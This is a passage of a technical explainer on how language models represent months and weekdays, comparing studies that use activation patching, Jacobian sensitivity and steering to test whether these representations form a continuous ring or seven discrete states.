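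So the calculation may not depend on how month names are spelled but still depend on how people write numbers. The extra answers of 114 instead of 14 also suggest this, since the two numbers share their last two digits. Feucht and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the model doesn't need to represent hundreds in month questions because the sums are always small.

The model's errors are weaker evidence against rotation. It answered every question correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 55 per cent of those that went past December. If the model were moving around a circle, crossing the new year should be no harder. However, Llama 3 8B missed only one of the 144 questions that Engels and colleagues asked, 78 of which went past December, so the difficulty depends on the wording, the scoring or the version of the model.

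These results are evidence against the circle as the mechanism of addition, but they don't show that the months lack meaning in the model. Llama still has to identify August as the eighth month before it can add, and then convert 14 to February. The results are also compatible with the intervention by Engels and colleagues, which changed the month that the model read from the question, because a model could read "August" from a circle and then add with numbers.

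Feucht and colleagues studied only addition, and only in one model, and they did not work out how the model converts the sum back to a month. For weekdays, patching worked as predicted only if Monday counted as 5 instead of 1.

### Seven weekdays or a continuous ring

A circle drawn through the seven weekdays also includes the points between them, which might represent intermediate times or might represent nothing. Engels and colleagues found some evidence for intermediate times in Mistral 7B, where "very early" moved a weekday's activation towards the previous day and "very late" moved it towards the next.

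In October 2026, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim reached a different conclusion in *Spokes, not a Ring*. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL, which all represent each weekday name as a single token. They drew a smooth curve through the seven average weekday activations. In sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", they moved the weekday token's layer 2 activation along this curve and measured the effect at the full stop. Equal steps had little effect near a weekday and a much larger one between weekdays, as if the model had seven discrete states.

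They also measured the effect of very small changes at each point. If $x$ is the activation at the weekday and $y$ is a late-layer activation at the full stop, the Jacobian $J = \partial y/\partial x$ describes how every entry of $y$ responds to every entry of $x$. The table shows how many times more sensitive the models were at points between weekdays than at the weekdays themselves.

| Direction of the change | Llama | Mistral | GPT-2 XL |
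|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, at right angles to the ring's space | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

Earlier research found that models are less sensitive to changes around activations that occur naturally. The seven points of low sensitivity therefore suggest that the weekday activations occur naturally and the points between them do not. The pattern is weak in GPT-2 XL, where it appears only along the ring. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that low sensitivity may not be a reliable sign of a natural activation, and that the choice of curve could affect the result.

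Llama represents the time of day, but apparently not as a position between weekdays on the ring. Adding a clock time to a sentence shifted the weekday's activation around the ring by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring weekdays were at least 44° apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. A change of the same size in a direction off the ring, taken from the difference between late and early times, moved the prediction by one to two hours.

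### Removing the weekday names from the output

The seven steps could be an effect of tokens, because the vocabulary contains "Monday" and "Tuesday" but no word for a point between them. A model that has to choose one might switch abruptly between them even if its internal representation changed smoothly. Gupta and colleagues reduced this problem by using sentences in which weekday names had only 2.1 per cent of the next-token probability at the full stop, compared with 73.9 per cent in arithmetic questions. But the scores of the weekday tokens still changed considerably as the activation moved around the ring.

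They therefore excluded the weekday names from the output. Before converting the scores into probabilities, they set the scores of 14 tokens, the seven names with and without a leading space, to minus infinity, so that the names had zero probability and the probabilities of the other tokens summed to one. They then measured how much the remaining distribution changed with each step around the ring. The changes were much smaller, but the seven peaks remained.

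Each weekday name's score changed most near its own day, so the score had one main peak per circuit. The seven-peak pattern was strongest in tokens unrelated to weekdays, and it also appeared in random sets of 14 tokens.

Gupta and colleagues tested whether those unrelated tokens showed the pattern because their output vectors resembled those of the weekday names. The model uses a token's output vector to score it as the next token, so tokens with similar vectors tend to have scores that rise and fall together. The output vectors of the most strongly periodic tokens were no more similar to those of the weekdays than random tokens' vectors were, so the names amplify the pattern but don't fully explain it.

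They report these controls only for Llama. The 14 tokens apparently don't include abbreviations such as "Mon", whose scores also changed. The scores of words such as "weekend" and "tomorrow" could also change with the day because of what the words mean, although this wouldn't explain why random sets show the pattern.

A larger limitation is that the control removes weekday tokens from the output but not from the input. The inputs include seven weekday tokens but none for a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday. In layer 2, an activation may still be close to the token's stored vector, so the seven states could partly reflect the seven input tokens.

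Another experiment in Llama partly addresses this. Gupta and colleagues used sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and read the activation at the final full stop. When the two days were two or three apart, the activations formed two groups, each in the direction of one of the named days. As the odds became more even, the groups moved towards the centre of the ring, along what the title calls spokes, instead of around it. Because the full stop is the same token in every sentence, the weekday's stored vector cannot directly affect the activation there, but attention could still have carried information about the weekday tokens to it. The same applies to the final "was" in the date prompts of Tiblias and colleagues.

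### Swapping only the weekday

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether activations for weekdays in ordinary text fall in the gaps. They took 16-token web excerpts, each ending in a weekday, and projected the final activations onto the ring's plane. Activations for the same weekday typically lay 0.65 ring radii from their average, while neighbouring weekdays were about 0.90 radii apart, so the gaps appeared to be partly filled.

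To find out why, they made seven versions of each excerpt by replacing the last word with each weekday in turn. They then subtracted the average of the seven activations from each one (mean-centring within a single context). The scatter fell to 0.23 radii, and the activations separated into seven clusters without any rotation to align them. Most of the scatter had come from contexts that shifted all seven weekdays together.

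This design separates the effect of the weekday from that of the surrounding text, but not meaning from token form. Replacing "Monday" with "Thursday" changes the day, the letters and the stored vector. Mean-centring removes the effect of the shared "-day" but not the differences between "Mon" and "Thurs", so the clusters could reflect distinct days, distinct tokens or both.

### Smooth changes near the output

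Some of the evidence for a continuous ring comes from *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, May 2026), which compares two ways of moving an activation from one weekday or month to another in Llama 3.1 8B. Linear steering follows a straight line across the circle, while manifold steering follows a curve fitted through the average activations for all the possible answers.

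Steering along the curve (manifold steering) moved probability smoothly from one answer to the next, for example from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday, while steering along the straight line (linear steering) made it jump between days that were not neighbours. To measure how natural the outputs were, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a curve through the model's ordinary output distributions and calculated each path's cumulative distance from it. For months, this distance was 0.36 with manifold steering and 1.09 with linear steering. For weekdays, it was 0.34 and 0.93.

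Another experiment worked backwards, searching for activations that would produce a chosen sequence of natural outputs. The resulting paths followed the activation curve more closely than a straight line did (for months, $R^2$ was 0.75 compared with 0.32). The shape therefore affects what the model produces, but this doesn't establish that the points between months represent anything.

Much of the apparent conflict with the weekday study comes from where each group intervened. Wurgaft and colleagues changed the activation at the answer position in layer 28 of 32, close to the output. By then, according to Feucht and colleagues, the model has finished the addition and formed a circular representation of the answer. Gupta and colleagues changed the activation at the weekday named in the sentence, in layer 2, so almost all of the model's processing came after the change.

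Moving an activation from one weekday towards another in a late layer can change the output gradually, even if the model never produces the intermediate activations on its own. Suppose each weekday's score is 10 times the cosine of the angle between the activation and that weekday on the ring, with the 10 chosen only for illustration. Tuesday's share of Monday and Tuesday's combined probability is then 2 per cent when the activation is at Monday, 13 per cent a quarter of the way to Tuesday, 50 per cent halfway and 87 per cent at three quarters. After a change in an early layer, later layers can pull the activation towards one weekday or the other before it reaches the output.

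Wurgaft and colleagues also used different prompts from Gupta and colleagues. They asked arithmetic questions with weekday answers, while Gupta and colleagues used ordinary sentences in their main experiments. But when Gupta and colleagues repeated their measurements on the arithmetic questions, they still found steps when they intervened at the weekday token in layer 2, and smooth behaviour when they intervened at the answer position in layer 28. The difference in prompts is therefore not enough to explain the disagreement.

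The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the layer, because the position in the prompt also changes. Gupta and colleagues could not have used the answer position at every layer, since intervening there had no useful effect before layer 18.

### What remains untested for "-ber" and "May"

None of these studies isolates the effect of a shared ending or an ambiguous name. Weekdays can't be used to test either effect, because all seven end in "-day" and none is also a common verb. The month experiments mostly report results for all the months together.

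The study by Feucht and colleagues provides some indirect evidence about "May". Llama correctly answered all 66 questions with a sum of 12 or less, including seven that start from May and another four whose answer is May. The ambiguity of "May" therefore doesn't prevent simple calendar arithmetic, at least when the word "month" comes first and makes the meaning clear.

A more direct test would take the activation of "May" from the start of a text, where its meaning is unclear, and patch it into "What month is four months after May?" If the model still answered "September", that would suggest it can use the distorted representation. Repeating the test with "October" would show whether any loss of accuracy was specific to May. Researchers could also compare the effect of the circle intervention month by month, since it removes May's displacement outside the circle's plane.

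This intervention would be less useful for "-ber", whose effect would lie mostly in the circle's plane. The map $P$ can undo stretching there, but $P^+$ then roughly restores it, so much of the distortion would remain. Researchers could instead estimate a direction for the ending from words that aren't months and add it to the activation at "March". If later layers used the ending to identify months, the answers should shift towards those for a "-ber" month. A random change of the same size would serve as a control.

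Patching between months and sums starts after the model has converted the month to a number, so it could miss an error in that conversion, but the resulting sums could also help detect one. If the shared ending made the model confuse September with December, patching from "two months after September" into an addition prompt would sometimes give 14 instead of 11. March and June are also three months apart but have different endings, and confusing March with June would give 8 instead of 5 for "two months after March". If the first error were much more common than the second, the ending would be a plausible cause.
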